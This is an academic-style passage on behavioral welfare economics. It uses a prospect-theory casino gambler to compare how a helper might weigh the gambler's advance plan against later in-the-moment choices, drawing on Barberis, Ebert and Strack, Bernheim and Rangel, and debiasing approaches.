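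The second view has some appeal for losses too. At the door, the gambler only calculates with the possible loss of 10 dollars, but an hour later the gambler knows what it's like to walk to the exit with an empty wallet. This roughly matches prospect theory, where the 10-dollar loss gets its full weight only at the table, so the planner does seem to underrate the loss.

But the gambler at the table also underrates a loss, because the 1/2 chance of losing 20 dollars gets a weight of only 0.268. If the gambler weighted both losses by their probabilities, betting again would still beat leaving, as calculated earlier, but its advantage would shrink from 5 dollars to 36 cents. With odds slightly against the gambler, the advantage would disappear. If the bet won with probability 0.465, for example, betting again would have a value of −13.82 with this weighting, against −13.37 for leaving. The gambler's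 eagerness to stay therefore comes mostly from underrating the next loss, and only a little from giving the last one its full weight.

The later choice can also be defended even if it is no better informed than the plan. In *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991), Tyler Cowen discusses writing on self-control that divides a person into a rational self concerned with the long run and an impulsive self concerned with the moment. These selves are lasting sides of someone's personality, rather than the person choosing at one moment. The rational self makes rules and binds the impulsive one, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Cowen thinks this literature emphasises constraint too much and that people sometimes need to free the impulsive self.

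Cowen argues that an overly strong rule-making self can damage a person's mental health and make them less creative and spontaneous. The impulsive self's well-being also counts, and because that self can act strategically, strict discipline may provoke it. A gambler who leaves their bank card at home might borrow from a friend at the next table, lose the money, and end up in debt to the friend. Cowen also thinks that markets and advertising can sometimes benefit people by encouraging the impulsive self, though this is harder to accept about casinos than about holidays.

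These drawbacks could matter in the two-bet casino because the plan is worth only about 20 cents more than staying home. If following a rule all evening reduced the gambler's enjoyment by more than that, staying home would be better. This doesn't show that the gambler should bet after a loss, though, because the gambler might value avoiding another 10-dollar loss as well as avoiding a strict rule.

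Cowen's two selves also fit the gambler badly, because which self is more cautious depends on whether the gambler has just won or lost. After a loss, the planner seems cautious and the gambler at the table impulsive, but after a win, the planner wants another bet and the gambler at the table wants to take 10 dollars home. A helper who always sided with caution would follow the plan after a loss and the later choice after a win, and would need something other than respect for the calmer self to justify doing so.

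### Choices based on plans the gambler will drop

A naive gambler at the table can misjudge what they will do later as easily as they could before entering the casino. After abandoning one plan, the gambler makes another and bets again because the new plan looks good. If the gambler will abandon that plan too, a helper who follows the decision to bet gives them a course of betting they didn't choose.

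Entering the two-bet casino is also a choice made in the moment, since a gambler who predicted their own behaviour would stay home. A longer visit gives the gambler more chances to make the same mistake.

In Barberis's main five-round example, where δ is 0.5, suppose the gambler loses the first bet and wins the second. They are back to even with three bets left. They think of a new plan: leave if the next bet loses, and otherwise keep playing unless they fall back to even. This gives them a 1/8 chance of winning $30, a 1/8 chance of winning $10 and a 1/2 chance of losing $10. The plan has a value of +1.15, while leaving has a value of 0, so they bet.

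If the next bet wins, the gambler will take the 10 dollars and leave. If it loses, they'll keep betting until they get back to even or run out of bets. So they really face a 1/8 chance of losing 30 dollars, a 1/8 chance of losing 10 and a 1/2 chance of winning 10, which has a value of −5.66. The gambler would rather leave than accept this, and would say so if someone offered it openly. Betting again is therefore a mistake by the gambler's own preferences at that moment, whether or not we trust the original plan.

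### Gamblers who never stop

Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End* (2015), proved that under their assumptions, a naive gambler with prospect-theory preferences never stops gambling. In their model, the gambler's wealth moves up and down continuously, and the gambler can stop at any time.

The proof starts from a taste for small, skewed gambles. One example is a fair bet with a 5% chance of winning 95 cents and a 95% chance of losing 5 cents. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting parameters, the win gets a weight of about 0.132 and the loss about 0.850. If value is proportional to money for such small amounts, except that losses count 2.25 times as much, the win adds 0.132 × 95, or 12.5, and the loss subtracts 2.25 × 0.850 × 5, or 9.6. The bet is therefore attractive despite the gambler's loss aversion.

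If the gambler's winnings move in tiny fair steps, they can create this bet without anyone offering it, by planning to leave when they are 5 cents down or 95 cents up. Nineteen times out of twenty they end up 5 cents down. At that point a new plan of the same kind looks attractive, so they stay, and the pattern repeats. Ebert and Strack show that a suitable gamble exists at every level of wealth, whatever the gambler's reference point. Since the gambler likes some of these gambles strictly more than stopping, they will also accept slightly unfair ones.

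The result needs several assumptions. Loss aversion must be finite, the gambler must be naive, and small skewed gambles must be available. Probability weighting must also be strong enough compared with loss aversion. In symbols, there must be some probability p of winning for which

w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. The first condition requires the gambler to give an unlikely win enough extra weight, and the second requires them to discount a likely loss enough. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting and a λ of 2.25, p can be as large as 7.2%, so the gambles needn't be extreme long shots.

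A gambler who never stops playing in a casino with odds against them will certainly go bankrupt. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats each choice made in the moment as final. At every moment the gambler chooses to stay, yet would rather leave at once than play until they have nothing. A helper who approved each choice separately would help produce a result the gambler never wanted.

Ebert and Strack consider the prediction unrealistic, and they explain why Barberis's gambler can stop. None of the five even-odds bets is a long shot, so the gambler has to combine several to make one, and near the end too few bets remain. If each bet instead wins with probability 1/37, like a bet on a single number in French roulette, a gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters never stops, however many rounds the casino allows. This gambler wants to play even the last spin, when there is no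 later plan to get wrong, so part of this behaviour comes from a liking for long shots.

Other changes weaken the result. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that the naive gambler may stop voluntarily if they can use chance, such as a coin toss, to help decide. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, studied cases outside Ebert and Strack's assumptions and found that naive people may start and later stop, depending on their preferences and on how the investment behaves. But chasing losses doesn't require tiny gambles, since the naive gamblers Hu and colleagues studied chased theirs with a fixed stake of one dollar.

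### Correcting the forecast

A defender of the in-the-moment choice can accept the objection and change the view slightly. The helper should follow what the gambler would choose at that moment if the gambler correctly predicted their own later behaviour. A gambler who is even with three bets left would then choose to leave. The helper only has to explain what the gambler will probably do after the next bet, without appealing to the plan made at the door.

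A naive person might not need much explanation to become sophisticated. Huang and colleagues model a naive person who revises their strategy to account for their own later choices, then revises it again in light of the first revision. In some of their examples, a single round of this reasoning is enough to make the person sophisticated.

However, the change has an awkward consequence. *Never, Ever Getting Started*, a companion paper by Strack and Ebert, studies sophisticated people who can't commit to a plan. Under most versions of prospect theory, these people never gamble or invest in the stock market, no matter how high the expected gains are.

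Suppose a gambler who plans to leave at 5 cents down or 95 cents up reaches 90 cents up. Continuing now offers a 95% chance of another 5 cents and a 5% chance of falling to 5 cents down. The plan began as an attractive long shot, but it now offers a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, so the gambler wants to stop. A gambler who foresees this knows they won't hold out for the full 95 cents. Huang and colleagues explain that when the same reasoning applies at every step, the gambler never wants to start. They also note that the proof assumes the gambler gives very strong weight to unlikely large losses, and that it covers only plans with an upper and a lower stopping point.

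A helper who follows correctly informed choices might therefore help someone avoid a casino, which sounds sensible, but might also help them turn down an excellent investment that they would like to make if they could commit to a plan for selling it. In such a case, better forecasts prevent an unwanted loss, but only commitment could give the person what they wanted, and that would require overriding what they prefer at some later point.

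### When no forecast is involved

The false-forecast objection doesn't apply to a gambler who has lost the first of two bets. One bet is left, the odds are even, and the gambler will leave afterwards, win or lose, so a naive gambler and a sophisticated one face the same decision, and both prefer to bet.

Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. With one fair bet left, a gambler who is ahead stops and a gambler who is behind continues, if the value function has the usual shape and the weighting functions meet mild conditions that Tversky and Kahneman's function satisfies. On the winning side, for example, the weights on winning and losing an even bet must not add up to more than 1. The loss-aversion parameter λ doesn't affect the choice when the gambler is behind, because both possible results are then losses or zero, and λ multiplies them equally.

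When more bets remain, accurate forecasts matter only in some cases. The following table uses the earlier five-round casino, with δ at 0.5, to compare leaving with the actual consequences of betting, given how a naive gambler will behave later. All values use the gambler's preferences at the time of the choice.

| Gambler's position | Bets left | Value of leaving | Value of betting, with later behaviour taken into account |
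|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 | 0 | −5.66 |
| 10 dollars behind | 4 | −13.37 | −13.47 |
| 20 dollars behind | 3 | −25.83 | −19.95 |
| 10 dollars behind | 2 | −13.37 | −11.32 |
| 20 dollars behind | 1 | −25.83 | −22.06 |

The naive gambler bets in all five positions. In the first two, they would prefer to leave if they correctly predicted their later behaviour, although the preference would be very slight in the second. In the other three, they would still want to bet if they knew exactly how they would behave later, including that they would probably chase their losses.

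So a helper has to look at the particular decision before dismissing it as naive. When the gambler is even with three bets left, the friend can justify taking them home by what the gambler wants right now. After the first loss in the two-bet casino, the gambler knows the odds and knows the evening will end after the next bet, so the friend can't appeal to a consequence the gambler has overlooked. The friend can then justify driving them home only if an earlier preference deserves more respect than an informed present one.

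## Counting the judgement of every self

A friend who can't decide whether the plan or the later choice deserves more respect might act only where the two agree. Bernheim and Rangel developed a general version of this approach. They judge people's welfare by their choices, without asking what tastes or motives lie behind them. When the choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave open which option is better for the person.

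### Comparing options by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel split each choice situation into a set of options and an "ancillary condition", which is a feature that may affect what the person chooses but that a helper shouldn't count as part of the options. Examples include which option is the default and when the person chooses.

To tell the two apart, they suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. If a helper picks the car, it is no longer "picked by the driver on Tuesday", so the time of choice is an ancillary condition. In the casino, the first bet stays lost whoever decides what happens next, so the loss is part of the options, which are "leave after a loss" and "bet again after a loss". The ancillary condition is whether the gambler decides at the door or at the table.

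The helper then chooses a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that will count as guidance. For example, the helper might leave out choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. Within this domain, option x is unambiguously better than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. The person may still sometimes choose a third option over x.

P* can leave two options unranked, but it can't rank options in a cycle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. On a menu with all three, x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x, so the person would choose nothing. But the framework assumes that people choose something from every menu. The same argument applies to cycles with any number of options.

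The argument relies on knowing what people choose from larger menus. Suppose someone takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a banana, and a banana over an apple. These choices form a circle. But if the same person takes the apple when all three fruits are available, they have chosen the apple once and the banana once when both were on offer, so P* leaves those two unranked and the circle disappears.

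Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs of options as possible without overruling a choice in the domain. Suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y and P* doesn't. Then the person must have chosen y on some occasion when x was available, and the rival criterion overrules that choice. So a criterion that never overrules a choice can rank only pairs that P* also ranks.

In a later paper, Bernheim gives the framework a different foundation. He doubts that people have a complete set of true preferences. He thinks they often weigh the different sides of their experience only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently on different occasions. If the gambler is like this, there may be no further fact about whether they "really" want to leave after a loss, in which case a helper who reports a conflict isn't missing anything.

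### The gambler's conflicting choices

At the door, the gambler would choose to leave after a loss, whatever they planned to do after a win. Once at the table and losing, the gambler chooses to bet again. If both choices count, neither option is unambiguously better, so P* does not rank them. P* also leaves the options unranked after a win, because the gambler would choose at the door to keep betting but chooses at the table to leave.

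A helper can still learn something from the framework, because the disagreement is limited. Bernheim gives the example of a man whose lowest selling price for two football tickets varies between 50 and 60 dollars, depending on how he is asked. We can conclude that the tickets are worth between 50 and 60 dollars to him, even if we can't narrow it down further.

We can find a similar range for the gambler. After losing 10 dollars, the gambler would agree to leave for 5 dollars, since betting again is as bad as a sure loss of 5. At the door, the gambler would agree to bet again after a loss if promised about $6.70. Compared with betting again, going home after a loss is therefore worth between −$5 and +$6.70 to the gambler. If a friend offers 6 dollars to come home, the gambler prefers the offer to another bet both at the door and at the table. This is an expensive way to help, but the friend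 doesn't have to decide which of the gambler's two preferences is the true one.

Counting every choice also makes it impossible to criticize some bad evenings. Under P*, no option is unambiguously better than one the person chose when both were available. A naive gambler who could have stayed home or followed any of the plans ends up with gain-exit, which they valued at −3.32 before play. If the whole sequence of choices counts, even staying home doesn't rank above that evening under P*. Bernheim and Rangel would let a helper exclude choices based on faulty forecasts, which could remove the naive gambler's decision to enter. But it wouldn't remove the choice to bet again after losing the first of two bets, because that choice involves no forecast.

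The result also depends on how the helper describes the options. Suppose the helper lists only the amounts of money and their current chances. The gambler at the table then chooses between a sure loss of 10 dollars and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, while the gambler at the door chooses between evenings with different odds. Because these are different gambles, the two choices no longer conflict. The friend at the table would have to allow the second bet, because the gambler always prefers it to a sure loss of 10 dollars. But a helper who leaves out the risks the gambler has already run is assuming separability. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will describe options differently, and argue that their framework at least shows where the disagreement comes from.

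### Agreement between selves

Economists often treat a person with changing preferences as a series of selves and apply the multi-self Pareto criterion, under which one option is better than another only if the selves agree. In the strict version, every self must strictly prefer the better option. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* matches this strict version if the person chooses consistently under each ancillary condition and every menu is available under every ancillary condition.

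This approach fits, for example, a shopper who will pay more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number. We can treat the shopper after each number as a separate "self" without believing that the shopper's mind contains several people. An experimenter can show any number before offering any set of bottles, so we can find out how each self would choose from each set. If the shopper takes one bottle over another whatever the number, all the selves agree.

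Counting every self's judgement doesn't work for the gambler. At the door, they can choose between staying out and playing loss-exit. After losing the first bet, they can no longer stay out, so no choice can show how they would rank the two at that point. We can guess that they would rather have stayed home and kept the 10 dollars, but that wish depends on a result they couldn't have known at the door.

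Economists who use the multi-self criterion usually fill this gap by assuming that later selves don't care about the past. Bernheim and Rangel object that no choice could test this assumption, and that it has a strange consequence. Suppose a person spends nothing until the last period of life and then spends everything. The last self likes this plan best, so no other plan can be better for every self. The plan therefore meets the criterion even if the person's preferences never change.

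### Leaving out choices made in stages

Bernheim and Rangel next consider a narrower domain, which leaves out choices made in stages. In such choices, someone may turn down a good option just because they expect to spoil it later.

Suppose a person values anything that comes after today at 95% of what it would be worth today, however far off it is. Given a single binding choice, they would wait 30 days for a reward unless they could have more than 95% of it now. But if they can take a smaller reward on any earlier day, then on the last day before the full reward they would take anything above 95% of it. The day before that, they foresee this and would take anything above 95% of that smaller amount. Working back to the first day, they might accept about 21% of the full reward.

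If such choices count, a reward 30 days away is unambiguously better than one today only if it is about 4.7 times as large. A reward a year away would have to be more than 100 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that, with periods this short, the unrestricted criterion may help with brief procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

The same problem arises for the sophisticated gambler without commitment, who stays home. If this staged choice counts, loss-exit isn't unambiguously better than staying home, even though the gambler would pick loss-exit in a single binding choice.

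Many economists think a single binding choice expresses one coherent point of view, while a choice made in stages mixes several. A helper who agrees can count only binding choices, no matter when the person makes them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a person with the kind of impatience described earlier divides wealth between periods, the only plan that no other plan beats under this rule is the one the person likes best at the first moment. In this case the rule favors the earliest self, although it sounds neutral between earlier and later selves.

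If a plan isn't the person's favourite at the start, some other plan must look better at that point. If both plans begin with the same amount of spending, we can change the first amount in the better plan slightly and it will still look better. The two plans now differ in the first period, so the person can only choose between them then. The later selves never face that choice, so they can't object.

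This proof is about spending without chance events, so it doesn't automatically apply to gambling. A gambling version would have to show that every plan except the favourite loses to another plan that the gambler ranks higher at the door and that requires a different action before the first result.

In the two-bet casino, the gambler can compare staying out with the other plans only at the door. There, the gambler prefers staying out to "one bet only", "always bet twice" and gain-exit, so staying out is unambiguously better than all three. The gambler also prefers loss-exit to staying out at the door, so loss-exit is unambiguously better than staying out. Loss-exit is therefore the only plan that no other plan beats, although P* still doesn't rank it directly above gain-exit.

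So an adviser at the door can recommend loss-exit without openly favouring the planner. The friend at the table faces a different choice, because staying out was the only option that beat gain-exit, and it is no longer possible once the gambler has placed the first bet. Leaving and betting again are then both acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel note that the same happens with spending, where the original plan remains acceptable later but other plans become acceptable too.

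With more bets, even the advice at the door becomes less certain. In Barberis's main five-bet example, suppose the gambler plans to leave when behind or back to even, and otherwise to play all five bets. This plan has a value of about +3.00. Adding a rule to leave after four wins lowers the value to about +2.27, which is still better than staying out. The two plans differ only after four wins, when the gambler at the table prefers to leave. So neither staying out nor the original plan beats the changed one.

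If the gambler could vary the first stake, the planner would regain control. The original plan with a first bet of $9.99 would be almost as good as with $10, and the gambler would have to choose it at the door, so it would beat the changed version. But it's odd for the plan's authority to depend on whether the casino accepts a bet one cent smaller.

Bernheim and Rangel also show that, for spending, counting only binding choices amounts to a revised multi-self criterion that allows for any views later selves might hold about the past. It rejects a plan if every self would prefer the same alternative under some possible set of those views. Later selves therefore lose their veto whenever their views about the past, which are unknown, could make them agree with the first self. A more cautious helper could require agreement under every possible set of views, but then one plan could never beat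 another that differed from it in the first period.

Other ways of narrowing the domain don't clearly help either. A helper could follow whichever preference the person acts on most often, but a gambler may make one choice at the door and dozens at the table, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that people may choose best in a rare situation. The helper could also trust only simple choices, but choosing whether to leave or bet once more is about as simple as a choice can be, and so is choosing between two complete plans at the door.

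### Asking the gambler which choice to respect

Asking the gambler which choice the helper should follow doesn't settle the question. At the door, the gambler would presumably say to follow the plan, but that answer is itself a choice made at the door, so it can't show that choices made there deserve more respect. If the helper asks after a loss and the gambler says "follow what I want now," that is just another way of choosing to bet.

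Bernheim and Rangel make this argument about a person who chooses one reward a day in advance and another when the moment comes. If we ask the person which choice should take effect, they have to answer at least a day in advance, when they are at least as far from the reward as they were for the first choice. Their answer therefore can't tell us whether distance improves judgement. We could ask which answer to trust, and then ask about that answer, but there is no natural place to stop, and the answers might conflict at every level.

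Adding these questions to the domain can't make P* rank more options, because each answer is one more choice that could conflict with the others. The answers are useful only if the helper also discards the choices they reject, which requires assuming that a choice about choices has more authority than an ordinary one.

Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) gives another reason for caution. Suppose a man can split a prize with a partner or keep it all. He splits it because he would feel guilty otherwise, but he might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize without consulting him. We can't find this out by asking whether he wants someone else to decide, because he would then be responsible for that decision too. A gambler might likewise be glad if a friend took them home, but feel humiliated by having to ask.

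Another proposal is for the helper to do what the person would choose in the helper's place at the moment the helper decides. A friend who decides at the door would follow the plan, while one who decides at the table would let the gambler bet. Bernheim finds it peculiar that the right policy should depend on when the helper decides, especially since the person may not know when that is. A regulator who sets a loss limit in March for a visit in June would side with the planner just because regulators work in advance.

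Still, asking the gambler can be useful. A gambler who says after a loss, "I want another bet, but please don't let me have one", supports the plan even while tempted to break it. A friend then knows that this support doesn't depend on being away from the table, but must still decide whether the request counts for more than the wish to bet.

### Weighing one self against another

If the selves agree on too little to guide the helper, the helper could compare how much each self gains or loses. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends an approach of this kind, in which a person deciding what to do gives weight to the values of their past, present and future selves.

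Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, also start from conflicting preferences, but instead of adding them up, they explain each choice as a compromise between preferences that a person holds at the same time. Several sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so they calculate upper and lower limits for a change in welfare. Bernheim and Rangel report that Green and Hojman judge welfare by unanimity among these preferences, and object that the method can depart from standard welfare economics even when a person chooses perfectly consistently, since a consistent choice could also be a compromise.

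To get a definite answer, the helper needs weights. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, show when a helper who is unsure which of a person's conflicting choices reveals their true preference should maximise

(weight on the planner × value to the planner) + (weight on the later self × value to the later self).

This formula is for the gambler's two selves, but it extends to any number of selves. The weights can express either how likely the helper thinks each self is to be right or a moral judgement about how much each self should count. Naik and Reck, unlike Bernheim, assume that a true preference exists, even if nobody can find out what it is.

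Suppose the gambler has lost the first bet and would have bet again after a win. Betting now raises the value for the gambler at the table from −13.37 to −6.92, a gain of 6.45. It lowers the value of the evening for the planner from +0.22 to −1.90, a loss of 2.12. The planner therefore needs about three times as much weight as the gambler at the table to outweigh that gain. If the weights are probabilities, the helper must be more than 75% sure that the plan is what counts before siding with it.

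After a win, the figures are 4.30 for the gambler at the table and 1.41 for the planner, again a ratio of about three. The ratio is the same because, in this example, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies both selves' stakes after a loss equally, so it cancels out.

The helper must also decide how to count selves who may never exist. Suppose the choice at the door is between enforcing the whole plan and leaving the gambler free all evening. Leaving the gambler free is worse for the planner by 3.54. It is better by 4.30 for a self who exists only if the first bet wins and by 6.45 for one who exists only if it loses, an average gain of 5.37. For enforcement to be the better choice, the planner's judgement now needs only about one and a half times the weight given to the later selves' average.

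Giving every self equal weight favours different sides in different problems. Naik and Reck show that for people who give extra weight to the present, equal weights can lead a helper to adopt the long-run view. Roughly, each self favours its own moment, and these biases cancel out when the helper counts all the selves equally. The gambler's selves don't balance in this way, so with equal weights and the values above, the helper lets the gambler bet again.

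### Whether the selves share a unit

All these sums assume that one unit of value means the same at the door and at the table. We can't confirm this from the gambler's choices. If we multiplied every value at the door by four, the planner would still make the same choices, but the loss of 2.12 would become 8.48 and outweigh the later self's gain of 6.45.

Both selves have the same value function, but that alone doesn't give them a shared unit. At the door the first loss isn't yet certain, so the planner gives reduced weight to it and to everything that might follow it. Suppose a stranger promises the gambler an extra dollar if they lose the first bet and leave. That promise adds about 0.34 to the gambler's value at the door and about 1.27 after the loss.

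Naik and Reck consider using money as the common unit. For this to work, the selves must start from the same level of welfare, and any given amount of money must benefit them equally. Under the original values, the extra dollar doesn't benefit them equally. If we rescale the planner's values so that it does, the planner's loss becomes about 7.92, which is more than the later self's gain of 6.45.

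The table compares three ways to measure what is at stake after the first loss.

| Measure | Gambler at the table gains from betting again | Planner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect-theory value | 6.45 | 2.12 |
| Difference between equivalent sure amounts | $5.00 | $1.49 |
| Payment after a loss needed to accept the other action | $5.00 | $6.70 |

The second row converts each option into the sure gain or loss that would be equally good at the time of judging. The third row uses the payments from the earlier example. All three measures fit the same preferences, but the gambler at the table has more at stake in the first two rows and the planner has more at stake in the third. The claim that the planner needs three times the weight therefore depends on a choice of unit that the gambler's behaviour doesn't settle.

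Philosophers face a similar problem when they compare the well-being of different people. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, discuss the objection that we can't make sense of these comparisons if well-being consists in getting what one prefers. One traditional response uses "extended preferences", preferences about situations that include having particular preferences. We could ask the gambler whether they would rather be a planner whose plan fails or a loser whom a friend drags away from the table. But the gambler would have to answer at a particular time, such as at the door or at the table, and the answer might change with their other preferences.

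A helper who can't settle on weights could choose the action with the best worst case, measured by how far each action falls short of each self's favourite. Naik and Reck derive a rule like this for a helper who dislikes uncertainty about the weights. With the original values, leaving falls 6.45 short for the later self, while betting again falls only 2.12 short for the planner, so the rule selects betting. With the rescaled values, betting falls 7.92 short for the planner, so the rule selects leaving.

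With the rescaled values, a compromise bet of 5 dollars after the loss has a smaller worst shortfall than either leaving or a full bet. The planner falls short by about 4.04 and the gambler at the table by about 3.41. But with the original values, the full bet still has the smallest worst shortfall, so even a cautious helper has to choose a unit before recommending the smaller bet.

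## Views on which neither plan nor choice reveals a true preference

A helper who weighs the gambler's plan against the later choice assumes that each is partly right. But the same probability weighting function and aversion to losses shape both. If these distort what the gambler wants, both could be wrong, and the helper should look for the attitude to risk that remains without them. Some economists doubt that the gambler has any coherent underlying preference. One of them, Robert Sugden, would rather judge institutions by the options they give people than by how well they satisfy people's preferences.

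### Correcting measured utilities

The idea of removing the distortions comes partly from health economics. Suppose a public health service wants to know how bad people find a back condition, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. A researcher can ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with the condition. If someone answers 90%, expected utility theory gives the condition a utility of 0.9. The researcher can also start from the 90% gamble and ask what state of health, for certain, would be just as good. Someone who follows expected utility theory would name the back condition again. But Sugden (2022) explains in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that people usually name a milder condition. They seem more cautious when they answer with a probability than when they answer with an outcome.

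Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed a way to correct such answers. They suspected that the first question turns the back condition into a reference point, so people see death as a loss from it, while the second doesn't. Sugden gives a similar example with money. You win a competition and can take 100 euros or an even chance of 250 euros. If you think of both prizes as winnings, the gamble may look attractive. If you think of the 100 euros as already yours, you would be risking 100 to gain another 150, which looks worse to anyone who dislikes losses.

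To make the correction, the researcher first fits a version of prospect theory to the person's choices, which gives a utility function, a loss-aversion parameter λ, and one weighting parameter each for gains and losses. The researcher then keeps the utility function but sets the other three parameters to 1. Losses now count no more than gains, and each decision weight equals the actual probability, which leaves an expected utility calculation with the person's own utilities. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, this largely removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of answer.

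A follow-up study, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007), used five methods to measure utilities and found that prospect theory fitted the answers best. But prospect theory's advantage came from comparisons between a sure outcome and a gamble. When both options were gambles, it did no better than expected utility theory, perhaps because participants distorted probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20 less than usual. In the two-bet casino, the gambler at the table compares a sure amount with a gamble, while the gambler at the door mostly compares gambles with each other. The study therefore supports the correction more clearly for choices at the table than for the choice between plans.

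### The casino after correction

Removing only the probability weights makes every way of playing worse than staying out, with values from −2.38 for loss-exit to −2.00 for gain-exit. Bleichrodt and colleagues would also remove loss aversion. If we set λ to 1 and leave the rest of the value function unchanged, gain-exit is worth 1/2 × 8.91 − 1/4 × 17.22, or +0.15. Staying out, betting once and always betting twice are all worth 0, and loss-exit is worth −0.15. So a helper who makes both corrections would advise the gambler to go in, leave after a win and bet again after a loss, as the naive gambler already does.

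The remaining curvature explains why. With α at 0.95, the second 10 dollars matters slightly less than the first, whether the gambler wins or loses it. This favours a likely gain of 10 over an unlikely gain of 20, and an unlikely loss of 20 over a likely loss of 10.

| What the helper removes | Best way to spend the evening, with fair bets | After losing 10 dollars, with one fair bet left |
|---|---|---|
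| Nothing | Loss-exit (+0.22) | Bet again (−6.92 against −13.37) |
| Loss aversion | Loss-exit (+1.41) | Bet again (−4.61 against −8.91) |
| Probability weights | Stay out (0) | Bet again (−12.91 against −13.37) |
| Weights and loss aversion | Gain-exit (+0.15) | Bet again (−8.61 against −8.91) |
| Weights and curvature | Stay out (0) | Tie |
| Weights, loss aversion and curvature | All five tie | Tie |

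The same gambler should play loss-exit, gain-exit or stay home, depending on what we count as a distortion. So the helper can't just say that the gambler's real preference is whatever remains after correcting the distortions.

Bleichrodt and colleagues kept the curvature of their utility function because it describes final outcomes, such as states of health, and the reference point matters only through λ. But the gambler's value function curves around the wealth the gambler walked in with, and Sugden infers that Tversky and Kahneman would count this curvature as a bias too. Tversky and Kahneman's formula and expected utility theory share one special case, in which α and λ both equal 1, the weights equal the probabilities, and a person simply maximises expected money.

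A utility function for total wealth would give nearly the same result, because it is almost straight over a range of 20 dollars. For someone with 10,000 dollars and logarithmic utility, taking a fair 10-dollar bet is about as bad as losing half a cent. Sugden cites the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that if the curvature of such a function explained people's caution about small gambles, it would also imply implausibly extreme caution about large ones.

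With casino odds, some of the disagreement disappears. If each bet wins with probability 0.465, all four corrections that remove the weights favour staying out, and also favour going home after the first bet, whether it wins or loses. But this agreement depends on how unfair the odds are. A bet on red wins with probability 18/37 on a roulette wheel with one zero and 18/38 on a wheel with two. If we remove the weights and keep the curvature, the gambler who is 10 dollars down should bet again on the first wheel (−13.26 against −13.37) and leave on the second (−13.59 against −13.37). Whether a friend at the table was helping or interfering would then depend on the extra zero, which would be strange.

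A helper who removes all three features avoids this oddity, because the helper would then advise the gambler to stay home whenever the odds are unfair. But the helper could give that advice without ever watching the gambler, because it depends only on the odds and the stakes.

### Judging choices by estimated tastes

Other economists keep the probability weights and look for choices that don't fit them. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, reanalyse an experiment by Harrison and Ng, who asked 111 people to make 80 choices between pairs of lotteries. The same people then made 24 choices about whether to insure against a possible loss. The insurance covered the whole loss, and its price varied.

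Harrison and Ng used each person's lottery choices to estimate a utility function and a weighting function. From these they calculated the sure amounts of money that the person should find as good as having insurance and as good as going without it. If these amounts are 17 and 15 dollars, for example, the person loses 2 dollars' worth of welfare by turning insurance down.

A helper could measure the gambler's choices in the same way. Going by the sure amounts calculated earlier, the gambler at the table values betting again after a loss at $5 more than leaving, while the planner values leaving at $1.49 more than betting again. Both the plan and the later choice pass the test, because both follow from the tastes the helper estimated. The helper can use this method to catch a gambler who misreads a payout and picks the wrong bet, but not to settle a conflict that the estimated tastes themselves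 produce.

Both approaches rely on separating the curvature of the value function from the probability weights, and a few choices may not be enough to do that. Our gambler finds an even chance of $20 as good as a sure $5, and so does someone who has an α of 0.5 and doesn't distort probabilities. If a helper removes the probability weights, our gambler should value the gamble at $9.64, while the other person should still value it at $5. The helper therefore has to know whether the caution comes from the weights or the curvature before correcting it.

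Further choices can reveal the difference. Our gambler would pay about $4.08 for a 1/4 chance of 20 dollars, and the other person would pay only $1.25. But this takes many choices, and real people answer inconsistently. Gao and colleagues note that the estimates for some individuals are imprecise or implausible, and that more curvature with less weighting, or the reverse, can explain the same caution. They improve the estimates by combining each person's choices with data from the whole group. This makes sense statistically, but if a gambler's own choices reveal little, the helper's estimate of what the gambler wants will come largely from other people's choices.

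### Whether the correction respects the gambler

Correcting someone's choice is easiest to defend when they have a fact wrong. A gambler who thinks the chance of winning two fair bets in a row is 40% should be told that it is 25%, and may then change the plan. But Barberis treats the decision weights as tastes, and our gambler already knows the odds. Sugden makes a similar point about the experiments behind prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman gave people the probabilities for each gamble, and those people behaved as if they were using other numbers, but this doesn't show that they believed the other numbers.

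Someone could reply that a taste can be unreasonable even if it doesn't rest on a false belief. In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is the right standard of rationality and that prospect theory describes people correctly, but she still thinks the correction goes too far.

Economists who use the correction hope to respect people's ends and improve only the means. They treat the corrected utility function as a measure of how much a person values each outcome, and recommend whatever gives the highest average value. Thoma doubts that the function measures this. But even if it does, she argues, the correction makes people neutral towards risk in pursuing what they value, while expected utility theory requires only that their preferences among gambles be consistent. Two people can value each outcome exactly as much as the other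 does, differ in how cautious they are, and both be consistent.

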